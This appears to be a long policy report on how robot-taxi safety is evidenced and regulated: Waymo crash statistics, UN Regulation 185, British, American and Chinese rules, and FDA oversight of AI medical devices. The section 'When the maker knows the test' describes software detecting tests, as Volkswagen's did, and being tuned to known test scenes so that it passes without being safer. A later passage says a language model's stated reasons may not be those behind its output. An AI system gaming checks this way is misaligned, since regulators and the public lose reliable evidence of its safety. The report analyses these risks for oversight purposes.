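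A full safety case contains many claims like this one. It also needs an argument that the list of hazards is complete, which no test can prove. Waymo says it divides up the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria, and assesses claims and evidence before it deploys a system. Its public summary gives no numerical thresholds, so readers cannot tell how demanding the criteria are.

#### The danger of arguing for safety

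People whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is and explain away the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects to safety cases for this reason and thinks engineers should try to show that a system is unsafe. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the danger, and that the people preparing it had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

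Defenders of safety cases reply that the people who write them can build the search for flaws into the method. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who research such arguments, want writers to look for "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false, and record how they dealt with each one. The reviewer's point about children is a defeater. A regulator can also require a separate team to attack the case. Other approaches don't remove the bias, as the 737 MAX shows.

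The replies are convincing but incomplete. A written argument gives a critic specific claims to challenge, which a stack of test reports does not. But it still needs a critic who knows the system well and has nothing to lose by finding a fault. Regulators have few such people, and a company's own engineers are usually under pressure to meet a launch date.

### The record of robot taxis in service

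In-service monitoring, the duty to record and report how a system performs after release, is the only one of these methods that measures actual harm. It has become much more informative since 2016, when RAND's hypothetical fleet of a hundred cars was larger than any that existed. By mid-2026 Waymo's cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week without a human driver, enough to cover 300 million miles in less than a year and a half. But Kalra and Paddock's conclusion still holds for tests before release.

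The main peer-reviewed evidence comes from Waymo's own researchers. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the crashes Waymo had reported to NHTSA over 56.7 million driverless miles with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same areas. They sorted the crashes into 11 types, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

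Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to the end of June 2026. Its cars had about 180 crashes with an injury over that distance, 82 per cent fewer than the roughly 1,020 its human benchmark predicts. They had about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with the benchmark's 58. The table shows the main types of injury crash, whoever was at fault.

| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
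|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles colliding side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Nearly half of the remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions, which a car cannot always prevent when another driver hits it. The separate figures for pedestrians and cyclists show that the better average does not come with greater danger to them.

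#### How the comparison works

Comparing Waymo's cars fairly with human drivers requires several adjustments to the human crash figures. Waymo leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figures, because about 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Finally, it counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because the average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with the number of human crashes would make its cars look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

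These choices change the size of the result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American motor insurers fund, made its own comparison by a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) began with 1,692 crash reports filed with NHTSA between 2021 and 2024, many of them duplicates. They removed incidents on private property, cases where a human was driving and events that were not really crashes, such as running over small debris, which left 736. They then read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. They included doubtful cases, which counted against the companies, and ended with 159 crashes, of which 64 involved driverless Waymo cars.

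Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 60 to 75 per cent. Its injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40 per cent less often, although the second difference could be due to chance.

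The two comparisons agree less well in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS put the human rate there at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. They averaged over the whole urban area and used police reports without adjustment, whereas Waymo weights its figure towards the busier parts of the city and adds unreported injuries. Waymo's adjustments are reasonable, since its cars do work in the busier parts, but the choice of benchmark changes the human rate fivefold. Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers in both comparisons, by 90 per cent in Waymo's and about 76 per cent in the IIHS's.

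Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. Swiss Re, an insurer working with Waymo, compared claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general. The reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent compared with people driving the newest cars, which have better safety equipment, so better vehicles explain little of the difference.

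#### What the figures leave open

None of these comparisons shows whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the cars' 50 million miles. But at the rate they give for human drivers, people would be expected to have only about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, and would have none about a third of the time. Over 271 million miles, they would be expected to have about six. The difference would be statistically significant only if Waymo's cars had been in no more than one fatal crash over that distance, including any that another driver caused. The company says its cars have not yet driven enough to draw a conclusion, and it does not report deaths as a separate category.

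The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely. But deaths might not fall if the software had a rare flaw that was usually fatal, such as failing to recognise a person lying in the road.

Average human driving is also an easier standard than the competent and careful driving that the UN and British rules require. Waymo compares its software with an unimpaired, attentive driver in tests before release, but it cannot compare crash rates this way because nobody records how many miles such people drive. This is less worrying because, even if careful drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would still be more than 60 per cent below theirs.

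Some of the reduction in injuries is unrelated to driving skill, because about half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty when they crashed and fewer people were there to be hurt. Waymo answers that it counts injuries to anyone inside or outside its cars, and that air bags inflate whether or not a seat is occupied. Crashes in which an air bag inflated in any vehicle were also 82 per cent below the benchmark, so empty seats cannot explain most of the improvement. But the comparison leaves out any crash in which nothing touched the Waymo. If one of its cars stopped abruptly and two others collided while avoiding it, the crash would not count against Waymo. Police records don't count such crashes against human drivers either, so the comparison is fair but omits this kind of harm for both.

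The results also apply only to one company, on city streets in places with little snow. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate a rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage, so it can cover every company that files reports. But this method cannot show whether a company's vehicles crash often. Espeland (2026) presented figures from these reports for NHTSA in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* and specified that she was making no safety claims. A company with a poor record has a reason to withhold its mileage, so we can't assume that Waymo's rivals are as safe.

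IIHS president David Harkey said in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Teoh and colleagues had to read hundreds of crash accounts by hand, and companies had blacked out some of them completely. They want NHTSA to require mileage by month, place and mode of operation, to keep one record for each crash, and to stop companies from redacting whole accounts. These changes would be easy to make, and regulators could not enforce any limit on crashes or deaths per mile without the mileage data.

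### When the software changes

All these figures combine many versions of Waymo's software, although strictly the count of miles should restart with each update. Suppose Waymo released a new version every four weeks and drove 16 million miles with each. Even if nobody died, the 3/n rule would show only that each version caused fewer than 19 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit far above the rate for human drivers.

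Injury crashes are common enough to be more useful. At its average rate, Waymo would have about 11 in those four weeks, and a version twice as dangerous would have about 21. That increase would quickly stand out in a monthly count but would hardly show in the combined figures, where the rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.71 per million miles. A regulator should therefore ask for results by version as well as the total.

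Waymo defends combining the versions by arguing that smaller samples give less certain answers and noting that researchers routinely group several makers' emergency braking systems together. The practice is sound for judging whether the technology has helped so far. An earlier study by Kusano and colleagues, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes, close to the present 82 per cent, although most of the driving since then has used later software. This consistency gives some reassurance about how Waymo manages updates, but it does not rule out a bad update in future.

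Waymo applies its safety framework, a set of tests and approval criteria, to each new version before release. Developers can rerun every old scenario on new software, release it to a few cars first and watch for changes. Whether the old evidence still counts depends on the change. A new screen for passengers should not affect the evidence about braking, but a retrained vision network calls most of it into question. Somebody has to decide which kind of change each update makes. Medical regulators let manufacturers agree some changes with them in advance.

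### When the maker knows the test

Volkswagen's software recognised when a car was undergoing an emissions test and cut emissions only then. A maker of automated vehicles could cheat in the same way, but it can also spoil a test unintentionally. If engineers know that the official test uses a grey dummy crossing from the right at 5 km/h, they will fix any failure in that scene first and may add hundreds of similar scenes to the training data. The car then passes, although it may be no better at avoiding a person in a red coat who comes from the left. Tests of diagnostic programs can be spoiled in the same way if the test scans get into the training data.

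Repeated attempts weaken even an unpredictable test. A system that fails in 1 per cent of encounters has only a 5 per cent chance of passing a test that requires it to complete 300 random encounters without a failure. But if its maker submits 20 versions that are no better, the chance that at least one passes is about 63 per cent. A regulator that sees only the successful attempt will badly overestimate the system's reliability, so it needs to know how many attempts there were.

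Keeping the test secret helps for a while, but the maker learns something about its contents from each failure. Secrecy also fits poorly with self-certification, because a company cannot declare that its car passes a test it has never seen. A regulator can instead publish the range of conditions, for example any size of dummy, in any clothing, from either side, by day or night. It can then buy ordinary production cars and choose specific tests at random. A maker that tunes its software to the whole range has done what the rule was meant to achieve.

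## How have road regulators set binding standards?

On 24 June 2026, governments meeting in Geneva adopted two sets of rules for self-driving vehicles, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (the GTR). Both come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that also writes rules on brakes, lights and tyres. They share a technical foundation, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), so a company has to do much the same under either. But only Regulation 185 can bind a country, and it was not yet in force in December 2026.

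The rules cover every automated driving system, from a car that drives itself in a motorway traffic jam and then hands control back to a human driver, to a driverless taxi. They don't cover driver assistance, which leaves a human responsible for the driving at all times.

### A robot taxi applies for approval

A company that wants approval for a driverless taxi under Regulation 185 must first have a safety management system, a set of processes for finding and reducing risk throughout the taxi's development, production and service. Auditors from inside and outside the company check the system periodically, according to Sidley's account of the draft GTR. This requirement is a management standard, like the one for American meat plants.

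The company then describes the taxi's operating conditions, including the boundaries of the service area, the types of road and their speed limits, the weather and light in which the taxi can drive, and the traffic it will meet. With a narrow description, the company has less to prove, but the taxi can work in fewer places.

Within those conditions, the taxi must obey traffic rules, respond to anything relevant to its driving, and try to reduce the severity of any crash it can't avoid. The bluntest requirement in the draft GTR is that the taxi's driving "shall not cause a collision", and, like the others, it contains no number.

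An annex lists things that pedestrians, cyclists and animals may do on the road, but the drafters still debated definitions. In May 2026 an expert from Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), some other experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the group left the question for a later meeting.

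Next the company gathers evidence from simulators, test tracks and public roads. It has to show that each kind of test is credible, which for a simulator means explaining where its results stop being reliable. Gardner (2026), a lawyer at the British firm Shoosmiths, notes that no single method is enough. Officials also audit the company's list of traffic situations to check whether it covers everything reasonably foreseeable. Such an audit might have caught the gap in Uber's software before the Tempe crash.

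The company puts all this into a safety case, which must show that the taxi drives at least as well as a competent and careful human and poses no unreasonable risk. The approval authority reviews the safety case and may ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests. UNECE's draft guidance also covers confirmatory testing, which gives the authority some results that do not come from the company.

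This review is the most demanding step for officials, and mismatches in the regulation can make it harder. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a September 2026 paper, the British government found requirements in Regulation 185 with no matching instructions for assessing them, so an authority could have to enforce a duty without an agreed way to check it. It also found instructions for assessing things that the regulation does not require.

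#### After the taxis go into service

Each taxi must carry a data recorder. The draft GTR requires protection against tampering, a standard format and an electronic connection through which investigators can retrieve the data. The company must also give investigators any information they need to interpret the data. An authority could use this data to check a crash report like the one Cruise filed.

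CLEPA, which represents European car-parts suppliers, objects to the amount of data. In *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), it warns that storing non-essential data would needlessly raise cloud costs and complicate vehicle designs, but it gives no figures. The objection may be fair for months of uneventful driving, but nobody knows in advance which data an investigator will need.

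The company must also monitor its taxis, investigate safety problems, report the serious ones to the authority and use what it learns to update its analysis of hazards. The European Commission and its research centre proposed guidance under which a company analyses every occurrence but may close a case without making every correction it has identified. The company weighs the consequences of the problem against the effects of making a change. This is sensible for learned software, since retraining a network to correct one mistake can cause another, but a company could also cite that risk to avoid an expensive fix.

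Crashes are rare, so the Commission has been looking for warning signs that a regulator could count sooner. It tested several measures on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from an American study of volunteers' driving. A score of 0.5 means a measure is no better than guessing, and 1 means it separates crashes from normal driving perfectly. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and the time to collision scored 0.832.

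Those are good scores, but a measure this accurate still raises many false alarms. Suppose one stretch of driving in 100,000 ends in a crash, and the measure flags 80 per cent of those stretches and 20 per cent of the rest. Out of a million stretches, it would flag eight of the ten that end in a crash and about 200,000 that don't. A regulator could use the measure to see whether a fleet is getting better or worse after an update, but could not treat each warning as a dangerous event.

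### Why the rules contain so few pass marks

The drafters relied more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on pass marks, partly because the rules cover so many kinds of vehicle. Regulation 157, on motorway lane-keeping, could set a formula for a car cutting in because a motorway presents a limited number of situations. Regulation 185 must cover private cars, buses and delivery lorries, on any road, with any combination of sensors. No list of tests could cover all these cases, and makers would tune their software to any list the drafters published.

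The drafters also wanted a text that suited both governments that approve vehicles before sale and governments that let makers certify their own. The international association of car makers praised the text for bridging the two approaches, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Either kind of government can ask for a safety case, but a pass mark is harder to agree on because every government has to accept the same number.

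Industry also influenced this choice. CLEPA reports that its technical experts helped "engineer" the framework and made sure it favoured no particular technology. Its members had an interest in the outcome because they would have had to redesign products to meet a numerical test. They may still have been right, and regulators short of specialists could hardly have written the text without these experts.

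Regulation 185 is therefore a behavioural standard only in a loose sense. It combines general duties with a management standard, and an authority judges whether the company has met both. Two authorities could disagree about the same taxi. A company also can't be sure before it applies how much evidence will be enough, whereas a brake maker knows that a stopping distance of 70 metres passes and 71 fails.

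#### Software that leaves less to inspect

The approach depends on a company being able to explain why its system behaves as it does, which is difficult with newer "end-to-end" systems. In these, one neural network does everything from the camera image to the driving decision, whereas many automated vehicles use separate programs to detect objects, predict their movements and plan a route. Japan told the drafting group in October 2026 that end-to-end systems respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on expensive detailed maps. But inspectors can see little of how they reach a decision, and investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure or trace its cause. Japan proposed identifying the problems first and then deciding whether these systems need separate requirements.

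In the same month, the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system", under which companies would follow set processes for handling data, training models and controlling changes. The Dutch see it as an advantage that authorities would not have to re-approve a vehicle whenever its AI model changed. This would remove a real burden, since a company may release new software every few weeks, but nobody outside the company would have judged the version on the road. Regulators could compromise by skipping re-approval only for updates that pass a fresh set of randomly chosen tests, but the Dutch plan is meant to avoid AI tests for particular products.

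### Two treaties and one disputed date

Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty whose members include the EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea. UN regulations under this treaty bind the countries that apply them. Most importantly for companies, those countries recognise each other's approvals, so a taxi system approved in one does not need approval again in another. The GTR belongs to a 1998 treaty that also includes the United States, China and Canada. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) explains that governments adopt rules by a qualified majority under the 1958 treaty and by consensus under the 1998 treaty.

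The GTR is in effect a template for national law. Each country that signed the 1998 treaty is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of the GTR, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). A country that decides it can't do so must notify the World Forum in writing and give the reason. Countries may also set stricter rules.

Mutual recognition saves a lot of duplicated work, but it makes every country depend on the authority that granted the approval. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements also applied to authorities that only receive another country's approval. Britain's representative answered that they applied only to the authority that grants it. This is reasonable, because a small country should not need a team of machine-learning specialists to accept a German approval.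 But a company could seek approval from the least demanding authority. In October 2024, Britain had raised the idea of peer review between authorities, which would help if the reviewers could see the whole safety case.

#### When Regulation 185 takes effect

Reports differ on when UNECE's global rules for fully autonomous vehicles would enter into force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said they were expected to do so in roughly a month, and ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) therefore gave late July 2026. CLEPA expected late 2026 or early 2027.

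CLEPA was closest on the timing. Under the 1958 treaty, the vote in Geneva only starts the process. The United Nations (2026) sent member governments a notice, dated 30 July 2026, that gives them six months to object. If no more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation would be adopted and take effect at the end of that period, about 30 January 2027. This fits earlier practice. GlobalAutoRegs reports that new UN regulations the forum adopted in March 2026 were due to enter into force on 20 October, also about seven months after the vote.

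The GTR did not have to go through this wait. The committee for the 1998 treaty established it in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). But it has no legal effect on a company until a government writes it into national law.

The EU can approve driverless vehicles before January because its own regulation has covered them since 2022. In March 2026 it amended that regulation to add specifications for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. National authorities may do the assessment themselves or leave it to technical services, the specialist test organisations they appoint.

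### The case for common rules

CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* reports that car makers have worried about a vehicle developed for one market being shut out of others. A company that has to prove the same thing separately to 20 governments spends money on paperwork that it could spend on testing. Siddartha Khastgir, who leads research on safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, expects common rules to reduce confusion and extra work for developers, according to the university's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026).

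Shared definitions of a serious occurrence can also improve safety, because countries that use them can pool their reports and notice a rare fault sooner. A country with few automated vehicles gains most, because it would take decades to find the same fault from its own reports.

The new rules mostly standardise what a company has to submit. Even within the 1958 treaty, companies may use different methods to show that their systems match a careful driver. Outside it, the United States has no federal requirement for a safety case, and China is adding provisions of its own. Some supporters therefore overstate how far the rules have converged. ERTICO, a European partnership for transport technology, writes that companies can now design one system that meets the safety-case requirements of Europe, North America and Asia at the same time, which may become true but is premature.

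### A beginning, in the FIA's view

The Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA), which represents motoring clubs and governs motor sport, welcomed the two regulations but did not regard them as proof that the technology is safe. In the FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), advocacy director Stefano Ammirati calls them "the beginning of an evolving regulatory framework". He expects experience on the road to be the true test, and wants governments to change the rules as evidence accumulates.

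The governments appear to agree. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a request for authority to continue the drafting provides for at least two rounds of amendments, with the last drafts due by January 2029. By October 2026, before the regulation had taken effect, the governments had a long list of problems to discuss.

Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, pointed out that readers could take the text on handing control from the car to a person to mean that the system must start the handover whenever the user asks. They want the system to check first that the user is able to drive, and to keep control until the user has taken over safely. They also want the car to stop any film or game it is showing once the handover begins.

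Britain asked what a driverless vehicle should do if help is due from a remote assistant and none comes. It also asked what must happen after a vehicle stops itself because of a collision or fault, which is when the Cruise car went wrong. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the European Commission proposed that companies should have an emergency plan for failures that affect a whole fleet.

The FIA also insists that responsibility must not pass to the user while the system is driving. It worries that drivers confuse automated driving with driver assistance, which can steer and brake but leaves them responsible. At the same June meeting, governments relaxed the separate UN rules on driver assistance, letting such systems start manoeuvres on motorways without first asking the driver to hold the wheel. ETSC had called the technology "risky" in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). The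 change may make the confusion worse, because a car that changes lanes by itself while the driver's hands are off the wheel looks much like one that needs no driver.

### How national systems differ

The UN rules leave countries to decide who is responsible for a crash, what penalties apply and where automated vehicles may operate. The table compares the main arrangements.

| | Who writes the rules | Who checks before use | What can follow a failure |
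|---|---|---|---|
| EU, under Regulation 185 | Governments, through the UN | A national approval authority, often with a technical service | A report to the authority, which can withdraw approval |
| Britain | Parliament and ministers, drawing on UN rules | Government bodies, which approve the vehicle and authorise it as self-driving | Fines, or suspension or loss of authorisation |
| United States | NHTSA for vehicles, the states for their use | The maker; some states also require permits | A federal investigation and recall, or loss of a state permit |
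| China | Central ministries and the national standards body | The industry ministry | A recall under the market regulator |

### Britain: a company that answers for the driving

Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, a year after Vallance asked for a transport bill. The Act requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles, which officials will use to judge whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. Ministers must consult on the statement and put it before Parliament, and either House can reject it. They must write the principles with the aim of making automated vehicles as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and making roads in Great Britain safer overall than they would be without automated vehicles.

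The second aim matters because a system could drive as safely as a careful driver and still make the roads less safe overall. It might replace bus journeys, which are very safe, or encourage people to travel much more. An approval authority that examines one vehicle at a time would not notice either effect, but ministers can, because the Act also requires them to monitor and report on how authorised vehicles perform.

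Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that is responsible for how the vehicle drives. This could be the car maker or the software developer. The company must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations. If nobody in the vehicle is expected to take over, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey and deal with problems such as breakdowns.

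The person at the controls is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives while the system is engaged. If the car runs a red light, the authorities deal with the company. The person must still respond to a request to take over, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. This is close to what the FIA asks for. It goes further than Regulation 185, which sets requirements for the vehicle but has no rules on who is guilty of an offence.

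After a failure, the regulator can order the company to put things right, fine it, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. It is a crime to withhold safety information or give false safety information, and a more serious one if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. The Act also provides for independent inspectors who, like air accident investigators, find out why incidents happened without assigning blame.

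Under a 2018 law, the vehicle's insurer compensates crash victims without requiring them to prove a fault in the software. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the company responsible. Unlike most pedestrians, it has the lawyers and engineers for that dispute.

Most of this has not yet taken effect. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to put the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027, and to allow small trials of driverless passenger services earlier under a separate permit scheme. In July 2026 Gardner wrote that work remained on the secondary legislation and guidance for approval, authorisation, operator licensing and monitoring. He expects UN rules to supply much of the technical content. A company would then use the same evidence for approval and for much of its British authorisation, but would still need to satisfy the British rules on who is responsible.

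### The United States: recall first, standard later

In the United States, the maker of an automated vehicle certifies that it meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and no federal official approves the vehicle before it goes on sale. The standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights and do not explicitly deal with driverless systems. The states decide on testing, deployment, insurance and enforcement. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) describes the result as significant fragmentation, with state governments as the main supervisors of automated vehicles on public roads.

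NHTSA's strongest power applies after something has gone wrong. American law requires a maker to recall any vehicle with a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk, even if the vehicle meets every specific standard. In effect, this gives makers a general duty over how their software behaves. NHTSA relies heavily on its Standing General Order, the crash-reporting rule that exposed Cruise, to find defects. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety research, notes that the rule also pushes companies to keep good logs and examine incidents quickly. A revision in June 2025 gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes.

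#### Waymo and the pickup truck

A recall from early 2024 shows how the system works when a company cooperates. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup truck backwards. The pickup was badly aligned and straddled a turning lane and a traffic lane. A driverless Waymo car hit it. The tow truck carried on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions caused minor damage and no injuries.

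Waymo found that its software had wrongly predicted where the pickup would go. Vehicles normally travel in roughly the direction they are facing, but the pickup was facing one way and moving another. Few people would think to put such a situation in an official test. The second car made the same mistake because it ran the same software.

Waymo wrote and tested a correction, began installing it on 20 December and had updated the whole fleet by 12 January. In February, after discussions with NHTSA, it filed a recall covering 444 vehicles, all of which it had already repaired. The recall created a public record of the defect and the remedy, and made fixing the problem a legal duty.

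Waymo corrected the software quickly, and an approval process that delayed the correction for months would have left the dangerous version on the road. But no official had to test the new software before Waymo released it. NHTSA could judge the remedy from Waymo's explanation and later crash reports. Under Regulation 185, a company can also act quickly, but it has to update its hazard analysis with what it learned, and the approval authority can audit what it did.

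Recalls are slower when the company disagrees. NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, in August 2021 after 11 crashes at scenes where emergency vehicles had stopped. Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis, but in December 2023 it recalled about two million cars for a software update that added more warnings and stricter checks that drivers were paying attention. Four months later NHTSA opened another investigation into whether the update was good enough, because crashes had continued and drivers could reverse part of it. The first investigation took more than two years to produce a recall because NHTSA had no standard for how a car must keep its driver attentive and had to argue from the crashes.

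#### Rules and bills in progress

NHTSA is changing some standards that assume a human driver, such as the requirement for a brake pedal. The UN forum adopted 92 amendments of this kind together in June 2026, so that its older regulations would work for vehicles without manual controls. These changes remove obstacles for manufacturers but don't set a standard for how well the software must drive.

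The agency is turning to voluntary guidance for that. On 31 July 2026 it invited comments on a new edition, which will be published in chapters. The comment period lasts a year. Possible topics include safety management, safety cases, behaviour after a crash and compliance with the traffic laws of different states. Much of this overlaps with the GTR, so the UN approach may reach American companies as advice. The agency's earlier voluntary self-assessments are a poor precedent, because few companies submitted one.

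Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt the GTR as law, although US delegates supported the text. One obstacle is that federal standards must be specific and objective, while a safety case requires judgement. Congress could create a separate legal basis. In February 2026 Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act. It would clarify and extend NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles, and it aims to replace state-by-state rules with a federal framework. But *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* still found no unified federal framework in November 2026, and the bill will lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January.

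Replacing state rules with federal ones would make compliance simpler for companies, but it would be risky if the federal rules were weak. When California used its power to suspend Cruise's driverless permits, it did more to stop the company's cars than any federal action did. A federal law that took that power away from states would need to give NHTSA an equally fast way to take a dangerous fleet off the road.

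### China: detailed standards and approval by ministry

China uses mandatory national standards, which have the force of law. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology leads the drafting of vehicle standards and decides which models may go on sale. The market regulator supervises recalls. China requires approval before sale, as Europe does, and has a national recall system, as the United States does.

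Mandatory standards on cybersecurity, software updates and data recorders for automated driving began to apply in January 2026. A separate standard for driver assistance followed public alarm about a crash in March 2025, in which a Xiaomi SU7 that had been steering itself on a motorway hit a barrier and three people died. The car had warned the driver only seconds before the impact, and the driver had taken over. In September 2025 Xiaomi recalled more than 116,000 cars to update their motorway assistance software, which in some extreme conditions might not recognise a hazard, warn the driver or respond adequately.

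That month the ministry published a draft mandatory standard for driver assistance, with a planned start in January 2027. It requires the car to monitor whether drivers have their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. An American regulator with such a standard could have tested Tesla's warnings directly. Makers would still have a reason to do only the minimum the standard requires, and a driver can look at the road without paying attention to it.

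The ministry has regulated automated driving one car model at a time. In December 2025 it gave conditional approval to two cars that can drive themselves on certain roads in Beijing and Chongqing, one at up to 80 km/h and the other at up to 50 km/h. Like the limits that the American aviation regulator first placed on small drones, these limits restrict the harm a mistake can do while officials learn how the system behaves.

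China plans a general standard for automated driving that follows the UN model. Its representative told other governments in January 2026 that the national regulation was based on the draft UN Global Technical Regulation, with additional and more detailed provisions to suit the Chinese system, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A company that has prepared a safety case for Europe should therefore be able to reuse much of it in China, but will also have to meet the extra Chinese requirements.

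## How do regulators of medical devices and aircraft treat software that learns?

Road regulators have not settled who outside a robot-taxi company should check each new version of its software. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure that lets a maker agree certain changes with it in advance and then make them without asking again. Aviation regulators have less room for error, and they plan to keep machine-learned software out of an airliner's most critical functions for now.

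### When software becomes a medical device

American law treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease and it doesn't work the way a drug does. Intended use matters more than code, so a program that sorts photographs of skin by colour is not a device if a company sells it to photographers, but is one if the company sells it for finding skin cancer.

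In 2016 Congress stopped treating some software that advises doctors as a medical device. To be exempt, a program must work with ordinary medical information, such as patient records and guidelines, and advise health professionals rather than patients. It may not analyse scans or signals from diagnostic instruments, so software that reads scans always counts as a device. It must also let health professionals review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the program. This last condition may be hard to meet for a program built on a language model, even one that avoids scans, because the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the recommendation.

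The FDA sorts devices into classes I to III by risk, and most software that reads scans is in class II. The evidence a maker needs depends on the route to market.

| Route | Used for | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly class II devices that resemble one already on sale | The device is about as safe and effective as the existing one |
| De Novo | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | The benefits outweigh the risks, given controls that later makers must also follow |
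| Premarket approval | Class III devices | Scientific evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective |

More than nine in ten authorised AI devices came through the 510(k) route. A maker can often satisfy it by running the program on old scans, without following any new patients. Comparison with an existing product is quick and cheap, but small losses can add up. If the FDA accepted each new program as equivalent when it found 2 per cent fewer cancers than the last, five generations would take detection from 90 per cent to about 81 per cent. (These figures are invented, and an alert reviewer would notice.)

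The De Novo route can produce something much closer to a behavioural standard. In 2018 the FDA used it for IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a specialist. The maker tested it on 900 patients at ten primary-care sites. The trial plan required the program to catch more than 85 per cent of patients with significant damage and correctly clear more than 82.5 per cent of the others. It scored 87 and 91 per cent. But those pass marks applied to one trial, and the controls the FDA imposes on later products mostly specify what a maker must test, not what score the product must reach.

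### Agreeing changes in advance

A significant change to a medical device normally requires a new submission to the FDA. This rule suits a pacemaker better than software that its maker retrains every few months. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to authorise a *predetermined change control plan*, in which the maker states before the product goes on sale which changes it will make and how it will test them. If the maker follows the plan and the device stays safe and effective, it can make those changes without a new submission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

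A predetermined change control plan describes the planned changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024. It differed little from the draft on which modifications qualify, and Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, thought the most noteworthy difference was a title that covers all AI and not only machine learning. The FDA issued a new edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August. It explains how plans work under all three routes and includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

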